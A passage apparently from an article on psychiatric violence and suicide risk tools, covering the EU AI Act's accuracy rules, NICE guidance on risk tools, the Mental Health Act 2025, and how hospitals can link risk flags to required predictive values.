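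The Act's rules for high-risk systems matter more to most hospitals. They cover AI in medical devices that need an outside body's approval, and other listed uses, including emergency triage of patients. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data for bias, allow for human oversight and state the system's accuracy in its instructions. The Act requires "appropriate" accuracy but sets no figure, and a developer could satisfy the wording by reporting an AUC without a PPV.

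The Act originally set these rules to apply from August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A buyer should check the current consolidated text for the date that applies to its product, but can ask for the PPV in the contract regardless of that date.

In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) gives different advice on risk tools for violence and for self-harm. In its 2015 guideline on violence, it advises inpatient staff to consider an instrument such as the Brøset checklist instead of relying on unstructured judgement alone. In its 2022 guideline on self-harm, it tells staff not to use risk tools, or categories of low, medium and high risk, to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment. Large and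 Nielssen's position is close to official policy for suicide but not for violence.

The base rates partly justify the difference, since attacks on acute wards are far more common than suicides. The argument is much weaker for homicide, which is at least as hard to predict as suicide. A trust that has stopped using risk categories for suicide would struggle to defend them for homicide. Guidelines elsewhere are no more exact. Ogonah and colleagues report that American guidelines call risk tools a useful memory aid, while European ones recommend structured professional judgement in forensic psychiatry without naming a tool.

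English detention law is also changing. Under the Mental Health Act 1983, doctors can recommend detention for treatment if it is necessary for the patient's health or safety or to protect others. The Mental Health Act 2025, which the government plans to bring into force over several years, requires a risk of serious harm. Decision-makers must also consider the nature, degree and likelihood of the harm and how soon it would occur. A prediction similarly needs to specify an outcome, a probability and a time window. A flag for "aggression" that counts shouting would provide little evidence about serious harm, even if its PPV were high.

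*Rates of violence in patients classified as high risk* urges caution when risk estimates influence decisions about a person's liberty. A hospital can apply this caution in its policy by listing the responses each flag may trigger and the local PPV each response requires. For seclusion, forced medication and detention, the policy should also require evidence from the patient's own recent behaviour that a clinician has seen or checked. If a tribunal asks why staff restricted a patient, the hospital can describe what the patient did, and give the flag's PPV if anyone mentions the flag.
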